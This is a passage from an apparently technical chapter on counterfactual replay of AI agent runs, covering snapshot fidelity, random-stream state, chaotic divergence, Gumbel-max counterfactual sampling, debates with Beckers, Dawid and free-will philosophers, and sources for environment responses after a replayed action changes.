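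The buying agent shows what happens when the independence assumption fails. Compare buying with waiting:

- In the one factual snapshot, where the item is in stock, buying is worth 1 more than waiting.
- Averaged over snapshots from runs in which the agent bought, the difference is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.
- Averaged over snapshots from all runs, whatever the agent went on to do, it is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

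All these runs have the same visible history before the choice. Under the independence assumption, the last two figures would be equal. Here, an investigator who replays only purchases will conclude that buying is a good policy in general, even though buying succeeded because of the cache.

Meng and colleagues had good grounds for the assumption in their own experiments, which used a local search service with deterministic results. They also audited their snapshots, counting a mismatch if any restored field differed by a single byte or if the same action with the same random state led to a different next observation. They found no mismatches in 20,480 restorations on one set of questions and none in 19,456 on another, which puts the mismatch rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence. The audit covers only the fields they thought to list, and they note that live services and irreversible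 actions would need isolation or an emulator.

They also bound the error from imperfect restoration. If replay changes the probability of any set of possible continuations by at most $\delta$ in each of the two branches, and scores lie between 0 and 1, the measured difference between the actions is wrong by at most $2\delta$. An error of 0.05 in each branch could create a false effect of 0.10 or hide a real one of that size. Using the bound requires knowing $\delta$, which an audit of listed fields doesn't supply.

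### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured what such an audit can miss. They built their own snapshot software for AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works through the hidden slots of a grid by calling tools. To isolate the environment, they replaced the language model with a fixed script that knew the right answers, made the tool calls and retried any that failed.

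With the tools working reliably, the snapshots looked excellent. The researchers restored each state five times and compared cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the saved data changes. All 144 checks passed. When they deliberately altered a single field, the hashes detected the change in all 45 cases.

They then made the tools fail at random, with a probability of 0.05 or 0.20 per call, and tested 24 states from six task domains. The restored snapshots still had identical hashes. But when five copies of each state continued without a fixed random seed, the copies differed in 17 of the 24 states at a failure rate of 0.05 and in 22 at 0.20.

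Starting every restored process with the seed of the original run only partly solves the problem. In a second experiment that did this, the five copies agreed with one another in 24 of 24 states at both failure rates, but they still differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. The cause was the missing position in the random stream, mentioned in the first section. The live run had already used part of the stream by the time of the snapshot, while each restored process started again from the beginning. All five copies had the same error, so comparing them with one another could not reveal it.

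| What Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared with the live run | States that departed, of 24, at failure rate 0.05 | States that departed, of 24, at failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh run from the start with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| A state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| An identical snapshot in a process with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| The same snapshot plus the position in the random stream | 0 | 0 |

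The seed alone did almost nothing to reproduce the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated random streams would have produced departures in about 45% and 84% of states, and they observed 38% and 83%. They also tried a single seed for all the states, which gave 18 and 24 departures, and chose the figures in the table as their main result only after seeing both. With either choice of seeds, leaving out the stream position is a serious omission, and saving it removed every departure.

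The final grades never changed, because the script retried each call until it succeeded and so reached the same result by a different route. An investigator who compared only final grades would have judged the faulty replay perfect. Such departures might alter a language model's behavior, for example by leading it to change its plan after a failed call, but this has not been measured.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that a replay study should report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separately executed reference run under a fixed script of actions. The reference can be the live run itself or a state rebuilt from the recorded actions. A certificate applies only to the script used to measure it, because a different script might touch some other part of the state that nobody saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say their repair does not prove that the state is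 complete. They found another such problem in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. Their software restored the database files correctly, but the running program kept using the old copies in its memory and raised no error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's larger claim is that the transcript of a failed run can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Researchers often attribute a failure to something they read in the transcript, such as an accumulation of earlier errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who says an agent acted as it did because of its history should test this by restoring the same state, changing only the feature of the history that the explanation names, and letting the same agent continue. They cite experiments in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a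 tool. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, an effect that would have been hard to guess from the original transcripts.

Editing only the history can give the agent a combination of past and present that no run could have produced, a problem similar to the empty cells of the previous section. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake ten steps ago. If an investigator removes the mistake from the history, the file is still missing. When an investigator wants the mistake's total effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting before the mistake or changing the history and the world together.

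Their experiment supports the demand for measured restoration more directly than the demand for executed tests, which rests on argument. When an agent is already at work in the real world, it may be impossible to restart anything, and the investigator then has to rely on experience with similar agents, as in the two-gate example from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. Pakhomov and Nijkamp allow for this by also accepting an indirect estimate, provided that researchers have already validated the method against tests they actually ran.

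### Where the search for state ends

The missing stream position raises the question of when an investigator can stop looking. In theory the answer is simple. A state is complete when nothing else about the past would improve a prediction of what follows, once the state and the future actions are known. In practice, the makers of replay tools stop in different places:

- *RippleCP* (2026), a study of checkpoints for coding agents, saves the files in the workspace and whatever the agent can see. It leaves out running processes and open tool sessions, so a server that the agent had started in the background would not come back.
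- *Planarian* (2026) describes software that takes consistent snapshots of local and remote state together.
- *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks each restoration against recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes before the agent acts. It still warns that replaying a finished run can diverge, for example at a command that depends on the network, and it treats any outcome that depends on the divergence as unverified.

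A theorem in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) can help detect state that a reset has missed. An agent with a frozen policy performs a task, then repeats it after its memory and everything observable in the environment have been reset. If the average outcome changes, either the agent's action probabilities have shifted from those the frozen policy should give, or the environment's behavior depends on something in the past that its observable state does not include. The paper deliberately introduces such a hidden variable to make an environment that has led to harm once less likely to do so again. An unchanged average is only weak evidence that the reset was complete, since the missing state may affect other tasks or outcomes that nobody measured.

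In an open environment, each thing added to the restored state tends to depend on other things that must also be restored. To reproduce the shop's stock at the next step, the investigator needs the other customers' orders. Those depend on what the customers were reading, on prices at competing shops and on whether a delivery van was stuck in traffic. Strictly speaking, the state must include everything that can influence the agent before the replay ends. No influence travels faster than light, but light could go around the Earth about seven times in one second, so even a one-second replay could depend on events anywhere on Earth.

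An investigator can shorten the search by isolating the agent, as in OpsWorld's simulated retailer. Otherwise, the investigator can restore the influences that seem important and accept small errors in the rest. How safe this is depends on whether those errors grow.

### When small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially, until two runs that began almost identically no longer resemble each other. If an error doubles every minute, an error of one millionth of the system's full range will grow to cover that range in about 20 minutes. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten minutes.

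In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the three-step counterfactual. They simulated two textbook chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, and added noise to both the motion and the observations. From the noisy record they estimated the hidden states, the parameters of the equations and the random disturbances. They then moved the starting point by 0.0001 along one coordinate, reran the equations with the estimated disturbances, and compared the result with a reference path from the same shifted start.

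For the Lorenz system, even with the true parameters, the computed paths visibly diverged from the reference path after about 500 steps. This happened after about 300 steps with the best parameter estimates, and after about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range the data supported. Throughout, the estimates matched the factual run well. A model that reproduces the log closely can therefore be useless for determining what would have happened otherwise. Aalaila and colleagues ran the same test on logistic growth, in which a population levels off at a stable size, and the counterfactual paths stayed within acceptable bounds even though the starting point had been shifted by 10.

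The step counts may partly reflect the random disturbances themselves, not just errors in estimating them, because the computed paths included disturbances and the reference path did not. In a chaotic system, even a path with perfectly recovered disturbances would diverge from such a reference. The earlier divergence with estimated parameters is more informative because the reference was the same in each case.

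Nobody has shown that the environments of language-model agents are chaotic in the mathematical sense, and they probably vary a great deal. The retrying script in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment behaved like logistic growth, since the differences along the way disappeared by the end. A shop with one item left can instead magnify a small difference, because an order that arrives a few milliseconds earlier can change who gets the item and everything that follows from that. A language model can also magnify small differences, including numerical ones in its own computation, when they change a single word and the rest of the text builds on it.

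A replay question can be well defined even if the system is chaotic, because a deterministic system in an exactly specified state has one outcome, whether or not anyone can find it. But real questions never specify the exact state. "The same stock, the same customers and the same time of day" fits an enormous number of slightly different states. If the differences die out, all of these states lead to the same outcome and the loose description is good enough. If the differences grow, the description fits many outcomes, and the question has a definite answer only once the investigator adds a probability distribution over the possible states and asks how often each outcome would occur. These frequencies can be much more stable than any single path, just as a region's average April rainfall is easier to predict than the weather on a given April afternoon.

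## Deciding whether chance events repeat

An investigator who has restored every hidden value must still decide whether chance events turn out the same way in the replay. Suppose an agent pays through a service, Provider A, that completes 90% of payments and drops the rest at random. In the factual run, the payment went through. If the agent makes the same payment in the replay, is it certain to go through, or does it go through with probability 0.9?

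Whether chance events repeat depends on the kind of replay. A pathwise replay keeps the random events that occurred in the original run, so it has only one outcome. In this example, the payment goes through. A distributional replay draws the random events again, giving a distribution of outcomes in which the payment goes through nine times in ten.

If nothing changes, the pathwise answer repeats the log. If the agent had instead used Provider B, which completes 80% of payments, a distributional replay gives a success probability of 0.8. For a pathwise answer, the investigator needs to know how the same random events would have affected a payment through Provider B, and the two providers' success rates don't determine that.

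### Environments that no series of single runs can tell apart

Armstrong gives a small example of the problem in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. An agent acts once, choosing left or right, and either action leads to outcome 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version of the environment, a separate coin settles the outcome of each action. In another, a single hidden coin, flipped before the agent acts, settles the outcomes of both. The table gives the probability of each combination.

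| What the two actions would give | Separate coins | Single coin |
|---|---|---|
| Left gives 0, right gives 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Left gives 0, right gives 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Left gives 1, right gives 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Left gives 1, right gives 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

As with the light and the two buttons in the first section, the statistics of separate runs can't distinguish the two versions, because each action gives 0 half the time in both. But if the agent went left and got 0, the chance that going right would also have given 0 is 1/2 with separate coins and 1 with a single coin.

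Armstrong's name for a full specification of how chance would turn out, for every state, action and turn, is an environment policy. Each row of the table is one. Two environments are equivalent if an agent acting in one of them can never work out which it is in. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents who share one environment policy, and who take different actions, still couldn't work it out by comparing notes. In symbols, let $r$ be an environment policy and let agent $i$ follow policy $\pi_i$. The probability that the agents see the histories $h_1, \dots, h_n$ is

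$$\sum_r \mu(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(h_i \mid r, \pi_i),$$

and for counterfactual equivalence it must be the same in both environments for every choice of policies and histories. The two coin environments fail this test. If one agent goes left and another goes right, their outcomes always match with a single coin, but match only half the time with separate coins.

Armstrong then proves that for any finite number of turns, every environment has a counterfactually equivalent environment whose only randomness is in the initial state. It can be built by drawing a complete environment policy at the start, storing it in the initial state, and looking up each result as the run goes on. For the environment with separate coins, this general method produces 488,281,250 states, although eight would be enough.

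The theorem gives each environment its own twin, so it doesn't show that chance is only ignorance of the starting state, or that a pathwise replay therefore always has a definite answer. The twin for separate coins has four equally likely initial states, one for each row of the table, and the twin for the single coin has two. An investigator who has only the statistics of single runs doesn't know which twin to build. The construction also assumes that the results of different actions from the same state are independent, because Armstrong calculates the probability of an environment policy by multiplying the separate transition probabilities.

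In software, the programmer may decide by accident whether chance events repeat. Suppose someone wants to simulate the environment with a separate coin for each action. The program draws one random number per turn and returns outcome 0 if the number is below 1/2, whichever action the agent took. This gives the right probabilities in ordinary runs. But if an investigator restores the random number generator's state and makes the agent take the other action, the outcome always matches the original, as it would with a single coin. Reversing the comparison for one of the actions would make the outcomes always differ, again without changing the statistics of ordinary runs.

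### How far success rates narrow the answer

Success rates do place limits on the pathwise answer. Suppose the factual outcome had probability $p$ and the outcome of interest under the alternative has probability $q$. The probability that the same random events would produce both can't exceed the smaller of $p$ and $q$. It also can't be less than $p + q - 1$, because the cases in which one or the other fails to occur have a total probability of at most $(1-p) + (1-q)$. Dividing by $p$ gives the probability of the alternative outcome given the factual one:

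$$\frac{\max(0,\; p+q-1)}{p} \;\le\; P(\text{alternative} \mid \text{factual}) \;\le\; \frac{\min(p, q)}{p}.$$

These limits come from the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that without additional assumptions, this inequality is all we know about the joint distribution.

Payments succeed with probability $p = 0.9$ at Provider A and $q = 0.8$ at Provider B. If a payment went through at A, the chance that it would also have gone through at B is therefore between 0.78 and 0.89, which is precise enough for many purposes.

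Failed payments are much harder to replay. Suppose a payment fails at Provider A with probability 0.1. With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the chance that Provider B would have completed a payment that failed at A could be anything from 0 to 1. It would be 0 if whatever stops a payment at A also stops it at B, perhaps because both depend on one bank, and 1 if B's failures never coincide with A's. The lower limit rises above 0 only if B is more reliable than A. If B completed 95% of payments, for example, it would have completed at least half of those that failed at A. Investigators mostly replay failures, and when failures are rare, success rates alone will often leave them with a very wide range.

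The average effect of switching providers does not depend on whether chance events repeat, because B's success rate is 0.1 lower than A's regardless of how their failures overlap. An investigator who needs only this average can sample chance events independently for each provider.

### Gumbel noise as an added assumption

A single pathwise answer requires an additional assumption about how chance works. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose one for steps with any number of outcomes. They wanted to know whether patients who died under their physicians' care would have lived under a treatment policy learned by a program.

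The order in which a sampling method lists the possible outcomes can determine the result of a counterfactual replay. Suppose a step has four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and that under a different action the probabilities would be 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A standard way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and draw a point at random. If outcome 2 occurred and the order was 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.50. Replaying the step with the same point and the new probabilities gives outcome 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would give outcome 4. The order doesn't affect how often each outcome occurs, so no data can reveal it.

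Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the new action makes it less likely while leaving outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome $j$ only if the change multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. In the example, this leaves outcomes 2 and 4.

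The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies the condition. It works as follows:

1. For each possible outcome $j$, draw a number $u_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. This is a draw from the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add $g_j$ to $\log p_j$, the logarithm of that outcome's probability.
3. Select the outcome with the largest total. Each outcome wins with exactly its own probability $p_j$.
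4. To find the counterfactual outcome, keep every $g_j$, replace each $p_j$ with the new probability, and again select the largest total.

Suppose there are two outcomes, X and Y, and the draws are $g_X = 0.2$ and $g_Y = 0.5$.

| Probabilities of X and Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (factual) | −0.31 | −0.42 | X |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.70 | X |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.72 | −0.01 | Y |

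When the probability of X rises, X remains the outcome whatever the draws were. When it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, X remains the outcome in two thirds of cases. If nobody recorded the noise, the investigator can draw many sets of Gumbel values, discard those that would not have produced the actual outcome, and apply the new probabilities to the rest.

The two payment providers show how much this assumes. If a payment went through at A, the mechanism gives a probability of 0.89, the top of the allowed range, that it would have gone through at B. If the payment failed at A, the probability is 0, because failure is more likely at B than at A and counterfactual stability therefore doesn't allow a failure to turn into a success. If the providers share nothing and their failures are unrelated, the right answer is 0.8 in both cases.

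The answer also depends on which outcomes the modeller treats as the same. The calculation above treats success at A and success at B as the same outcome. If a receipt from A and a receipt from B count as different outcomes, while a failure is the same outcome at both, the answer for the failed payment rises from 0 to about 0.29. If failures at A and B also count as different outcomes, the two providers share no Gumbel noise, and the answer becomes 0.8.

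Oberst and Sontag state that data can't distinguish their mechanism from others that produce the same probabilities. They recommend using it to find cases that an expert should look at. They demonstrated this with a program that learned a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without access to their glucose levels or diabetes status. In 10% of the cases, the patient had died and the replay suggested that the learned policy would most likely have saved them. The learned policy was actually worse than the one used to treat the patients, and examining individual cases showed why. It would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

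Language models are a more favorable case, because an engineer can build the assumption into the program. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and a separate routine, the sampler, picks one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) presents a sampler that uses Gumbel noise and saves the state of the random number generator at each position in the text. To replay with a change, the method alters a token and lets the model continue with the original noise. The result is what the same program would have written with that noise, provided that the original run used this sampler. Adding Gumbel noise afterwards to a run that used another sampler describes a different program.

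In one example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who seeks a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve after the first sentence and had the model continue from there. The new story departed from the original after a few tokens with fresh noise, but only after another full sentence with the original noise. In the original, Lyra reaches for gold and loses everything, while in the version that reused the noise, Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Across 4,000 altered outputs from two models, reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original on average than drawing fresh noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same procedure to student writing.

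Shared noise also lets an investigator compare two options with fewer runs, even if the investigator doesn't believe the counterfactual. If the options have success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 and are tested with independent noise, the difference between one pair of results has variance $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. Sharing Gumbel noise between the two tests leaves the average difference unchanged but reduces the variance to 0.09, so the investigator needs about a third as many pairs to estimate that average equally well.

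### The case for drawing afresh

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that people usually don't need any of this machinery. To learn what a language model might have answered to a different prompt, run it on that prompt. If the factual prompt was $x$, the output was $y$ and the different prompt is $x^*$, then

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*).$$

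The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$ or $y$, so the model's actual answer is irrelevant. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. It works on any language model, including commercial ones whose samplers outsiders can't inspect.

Beckers derives his rule from a more general account, nondeterministic causal models, in which a variable can be random even when all its causes are fixed. A variable keeps its factual value if all its causes keep theirs, and otherwise gets a fresh draw from its usual distribution, so the rule is pathwise for some events and distributional for others. Each token of a language model's output depends on all the text before it, so a change anywhere in the prompt means fresh draws for the whole answer. By contrast, if the arrival of a delivery at a shop was a matter of chance but had nothing to do with the agent, the rule keeps the delivery as it was and redraws whatever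 the agent influenced.

One of Beckers's objections to using Gumbel noise instead is that the details of a sampler are the wrong thing to hold fixed. Suppose a program seeds its random number generator with the date and time, and someone ran it on a Tuesday. If we take the program literally, supposing that it had been Wednesday would change the most likely answer to a different prompt, which is absurd as an account of what the model would have said.

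Another objection is that Gumbel noise adds more than counterfactual stability requires. In an example Beckers takes from earlier work, a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and produces the second. A new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability permits either the first or the third output. A fresh draw gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65, and Beckers sees no reason for the shift.

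He accepts that people sometimes want a counterfactual answer to stay close to the original, and he lets them request this explicitly by listing the admissible outcomes and conditioning on that list. Requiring closeness can change the result greatly. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with equal probabilities under both prompts, and picked 1. A fresh draw would give 1 again with probability 1 in 1,000, whereas counterfactual stability would make the result 1 every time.

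Beckers's rule, however, makes a sharp jump, since an unchanged prompt returns the original answer with certainty, but adding one comma produces a completely fresh one. The Tuesday example is also less troubling for someone debugging one logged run, who can treat the generator's position as one more piece of hidden state and reasonably ask what this program, in this state, would have written.

The more important disagreement is about whether the model leaves anything out. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) says that if we take a probabilistic causal model to be complete, the outcomes a variable would have under different circumstances must be independent of one another. Completeness is a sensible idealization for a language model's sampler, because engineers design the random numbers to be unrelated to anything else. It usually isn't for a shop or a payment network.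 If a modeller applies Beckers's rule to Armstrong's single-coin environment without knowing about the hidden coin, they will conclude that choosing right would have given 1 with probability 1/2, when the true probability is 0 or 1.

### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argues that we don't need counterfactuals to predict the effects of an action, and that they can mislead us. He points out that nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment the patient didn't receive. Nobody can test assumptions about that outcome either, although the conclusions may depend on them.

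In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid distinguishes counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone takes a given action. He complains that some quantities become identifiable only "because you've invented something". The Gumbel answer for the failed payment fits that description, since the 0 comes from the rule and not from any record of payments.

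The disagreement affects the mathematics. As *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) explains, the usual approach puts the outcomes under all possible treatments into one joint probability distribution. Dawid uses a separate distribution for each treatment, such as one for payments through A and another for payments through B. On his approach, there is no fact about how the two outcomes of a particular payment would have been related. Someone choosing a provider for the next payment needs only the two separate distributions.

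Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, replied in *Comment* (Pearl, 2000) that scientists often make claims about values nobody has observed. Under Ohm's law, for example, the ratio of voltage to current in a resistor is constant for all currents, including those nobody has tried. This is a good reply where the environment follows a deterministic law that people can test in other cases. It helps less with a payment service that fails at random, because a law that gives only probabilities does not determine the joint distribution.

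*A First Course in Causal Inference* takes a middle position. It agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution of the outcomes under two treatments is metaphysical, since no data could refute a claim about it. But it says he goes too far if he also calls the distribution under each treatment alone metaphysical, because experiments can refute claims about that. The two sides have moved closer in some respects. Pearl's *Causation and decision* (2022) calls Dawid's later framework compatible in many ways with causal graphs, though Dawid replied in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022) that Pearl had misunderstood his proposals.

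Dawid's premise is weaker for software, because an investigator with a complete snapshot of a simulator can run both actions from it and see both results, whereas no doctor can restore a patient to last week. The investigator can also tell Armstrong's two environments apart by restoring the snapshot taken just before the agent went left, sending the agent right, and repeating this many times with a new random seed each time. If the environment uses a single coin, the result is always the same, because the coin has already landed and is part of the snapshot. If it has yet to toss a separate coin for going right, the result varies, which shows that some of the chance came after the restart.

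The snapshot doesn't determine how to treat chance events that happen after it. If the investigator also restores the random number generator, replaying the other action gives one result, but that result may depend on an arbitrary detail of the code, such as the direction of a comparison. Dawid's objection applies in that case, and it applies fully to an open environment, where nobody can take a complete snapshot.

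An investigator explaining a particular failure can't follow Dawid's advice to ask only about the next case. The answer may have to be a range. For the failed payment, the investigator could report that B would have completed it with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, or look for evidence about whether the two providers share a bank. If they share nothing, the probability is 0.8. The investigator would learn more from that evidence than from any assumption about the noise.

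### When the runs make different numbers of draws

An investigator who has every random number from the factual run may still be unable to reuse them. A program typically takes random numbers from one stream as it needs them. Suppose a tool call fails if the next number is below 0.10, and the agent makes one extra search in the rerun. That search uses up a number, so later calls receive different numbers than they did in the factual run, and some may fail where they originally succeeded.

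| Next random number | Factual run | Rerun with an extra search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Search works | Search works |
| 0.45 | Price check works | Extra search works |
| 0.81 | Payment works | Price check works |
| 0.07 | (not used) | Payment fails |

The payment fails in the rerun because the extra search moved every later event one place along the stream. An investigator comparing the two outcomes would conclude that searching twice made the payment fail. In a sense it did, given this stream, but the result is not evidence of how searching affects payments in general.

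Chatzi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by saving the generator's state at every position, so the twelfth token of the new text uses the same noise as the twelfth token of the old. But if the change replaces "blue" with "dark purple", the rest of the sentence shifts by a word. Noise that helped select a noun in the original may now help select a verb. The program still gives a single output, but the match between old and new noise no longer means much.

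A better method attaches the random numbers to events. The first payment attempt and the first price check each get their own number, however many searches come before them. This fixes the example in the table, because the payment keeps 0.81 and goes through. The extra search has no counterpart in the factual run, so it needs a fresh number, which makes the replay partly distributional.

The method also requires a rule for when events in two runs count as the same event. Suppose customers arrive at a shop at random, and in the factual run the third customer bought the last lamp. In the rerun, the agent's purchase crashes the shop's website for a minute, and one customer gives up. The next customer to arrive could be treated as the third, and given the third customer's random numbers, or as the fourth. The lamp may sell if random numbers are assigned by place in the queue, but it may not if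 they are assigned by person or time of day. Nothing in the shop's records shows which rule is correct. As the runs diverge, the investigator has to make more of these decisions, and the answer depends more on them.

Some of these problems don't arise in a system with a fixed order of steps. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) asked what would have happened if an operator had given a different written request to an agent that configures a mobile phone network. Their method reuses the agent's recorded Gumbel noise. It can't record the network's noise, so it uses a simplified simulator to infer that noise from what the network did. Across 100 test cases, the method's average prediction error was 0.15 for data throughput and 0.35 for delay, against 0.28 and 0.52 for running the whole system again with fresh noise.

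The size of this advantage depends on what counts as the right answer. Farzaneh and colleagues obtained the true counterfactual by rerunning a detailed emulator of the network with the same random seed, which is a pathwise standard. Their method recovers that counterfactual well. A fresh run estimates something different, so its larger error against this standard doesn't make it a worse guide to how the network usually behaves. Some of the altered requests can also change the number of phones, and whether the same seed then produces the same random events depends on how the emulator assigns its random numbers.

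Shah draws everything afresh after the change, so there is no need to match events, but this answers the distributional question instead of the pathwise one.

### Whether an exact rollback has a probability

A distributional replay needs a probability distribution to draw from. In a simulator, the programmer supplies it. In the real world, we might assume that if we could return everything to exactly its earlier state and rerun it many times, each outcome would occur with some definite frequency. Philosophers have examined this assumption closely in a debate about free will.

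In 2000 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined a woman, Alice, who is deciding whether to lie. The past and the laws of physics don't determine her choice. After she chooses, God returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again, a thousand times. Sometimes Alice lies and sometimes she tells the truth. Van Inwagen thought the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle at some value. If it settles at 0.3, then Alice had a 30% chance of lying each time, including the first, and her choice seems to be a matter of luck. He concluded that it is a mystery how such a choice could be free.

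Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects to the claim that the proportion would settle down. The reason to expect it to settle is the law of large numbers. In repeated independent trials with the same probability $p$ of success, the proportion of successes is increasingly likely to be close to $p$ as the number of trials grows. The law applies only if there is such a $p$. Van Inwagen was trying to show that Alice's lie has a probability, so he can't use the law without assuming his conclusion.

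Without that assumption, she argues, the story does not rule out a pattern in which Alice lies in the first rerun, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then never settle. It would be 10% after 10 reruns, 91% after 100, about 9% after 1,000 and about 91% after 10,000.

Calling such a pattern an incredible coincidence assumes once again that Alice's choices have probabilities. This is so even though each rerun starts from exactly the same state and Alice could not tell from anything in her world whether she is in rerun 10 or rerun 11. Buchak regards whether choices have probabilities as an empirical question that nobody can ever test. She adds that current physics may not settle it, since on one reading quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result if someone makes a certain measurement, but no probability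 that the person will make it.

Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts that the thought experiment doesn't establish a definite frequency, but he argues for probabilities in another way. A rational agent's reasons must have some influence on what she does, and stronger reasons should tend to have more influence. If Alice's choice is open and she has much better reasons to tell the truth than to lie, it is hard to see how her reasons could influence her except by making her more likely to tell the truth. He concludes that her options have objective probabilities before she chooses. These may not be exact numbers. The chance that she tells the truth might be "about 0.8", or just "higher than the chance that she lies", with no further fact about its size.

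*Rolling back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér 2020) challenges the view that an agent's choice can have an objective probability without being a matter of chance. It argues that we should posit such probabilities only if they explain something, and that they can do so only where chance plays a part. If so, someone who believes that agents control their choices in a way that excludes chance should give up the probabilities, which leads back to Buchak's position.

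This debate affects when a replay is well defined. If Buchak's possibility is real, even the complete description of an exact rollback can fail to determine a single outcome or a single probability distribution. If Schlosser is right that some probabilities are inexact, a rollback fits a range of distributions, which may still be enough to say that one outcome was more likely than another.

The doubt matters little in practice for the agent's own sampling, because a language model computes a probability for each possible token and its sampler follows those probabilities closely enough for any ordinary purpose. It matters more for the people in an open environment. A modeller may know that 30% of customers who look at a lamp buy it, and that figure can be reliable for customers in general. But using it in a replay as the chance that a particular customer would have bought the last lamp at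 that moment requires a further assumption, which nobody can check because they can't return the customer to that moment.

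## Continuing the environment after the new run departs from the record

Suppose an agent offers $400 for a second-hand bicycle. The seller refuses and sells it to someone else that evening for $450. An investigator restores the agent to the moment before its offer, with every hidden value and random number in place, and this time the agent offers $500. The log doesn't contain the seller's answer to $500, because nobody made her that offer in the original run.

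In any replay that changes an action, something has to supply the environment's responses from the first changed action onward. The source can be the recording, a restored copy of the environment, the live environment at a later time, or a simulator, and each choice answers a different question.

| Source of the response | What the agent receives after offering $500 | Question being answered |
|---|---|---|
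| The recording | The refusal that followed the $400 offer | What would the agent do if it received the same messages again? |
| A restored copy | A reply from the seller's software, if the seller is a program and someone saved its state | What would have happened at the time? |
| The live environment, later | The news that the bicycle has gone | What happens if the agent makes this offer now? |
| A simulator | Whatever the model of the seller produces | What would happen if sellers behaved like the model? |

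### Playing back the recording

A recording is a good source for anything the agent can't influence, such as a weather forecast. It can also show the step at which a modified agent would first act differently, because the log covers everything the agent does until then. After that step, the recorded responses can be stale. If the agent deletes a file during the rerun and then lists the folder, the recorded listing still includes the file. The agent may conclude that the deletion failed and try again. The investigator is then studying the agent's reaction to a contradiction that the playback created.

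Software can catch some of these cases. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix bugs in real software projects, and a few of the projects' tests contact outside websites. They recorded every request and response while running the official solution. During training, their software plays back a response only if the new request matches a recorded one in type, address and content. Otherwise it raises an error, and they exclude the task.

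Stopping the replay when a request has no recorded match is safer than returning the nearest recorded response, but it limits the replay to tasks in which the agent's different actions send no new requests to the outside world. Even a response recorded for an identical request can be out of date. If the agent places an order and then opens its list of orders, the replay may return a list recorded before the order existed.

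### Continuing from a restored copy

A restored copy can respond to new actions. Li and colleagues call an environment forkable over $h$ steps if every fixed sequence of $h$ actions produces the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original state. This requirement is strong because it covers all such sequences, including ones nobody has tried.

They use such copies to decide how much credit each step of a run deserves. The usual training method compares a run's final result with other attempts at the same task, and gives every step in the run the same credit. Their method, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, selects up to four steps per run, favoring those where the model was uncertain and those that change files. For each selected step, it does the following:

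1. Restore the project to its state before the step.
2. Have the model choose a different action.
3. Let the model continue on its own to the end of the task.
4. Score the result 1 if the final code passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if it fails, and subtract this from the score of the original run. The difference is the credit for the original action.

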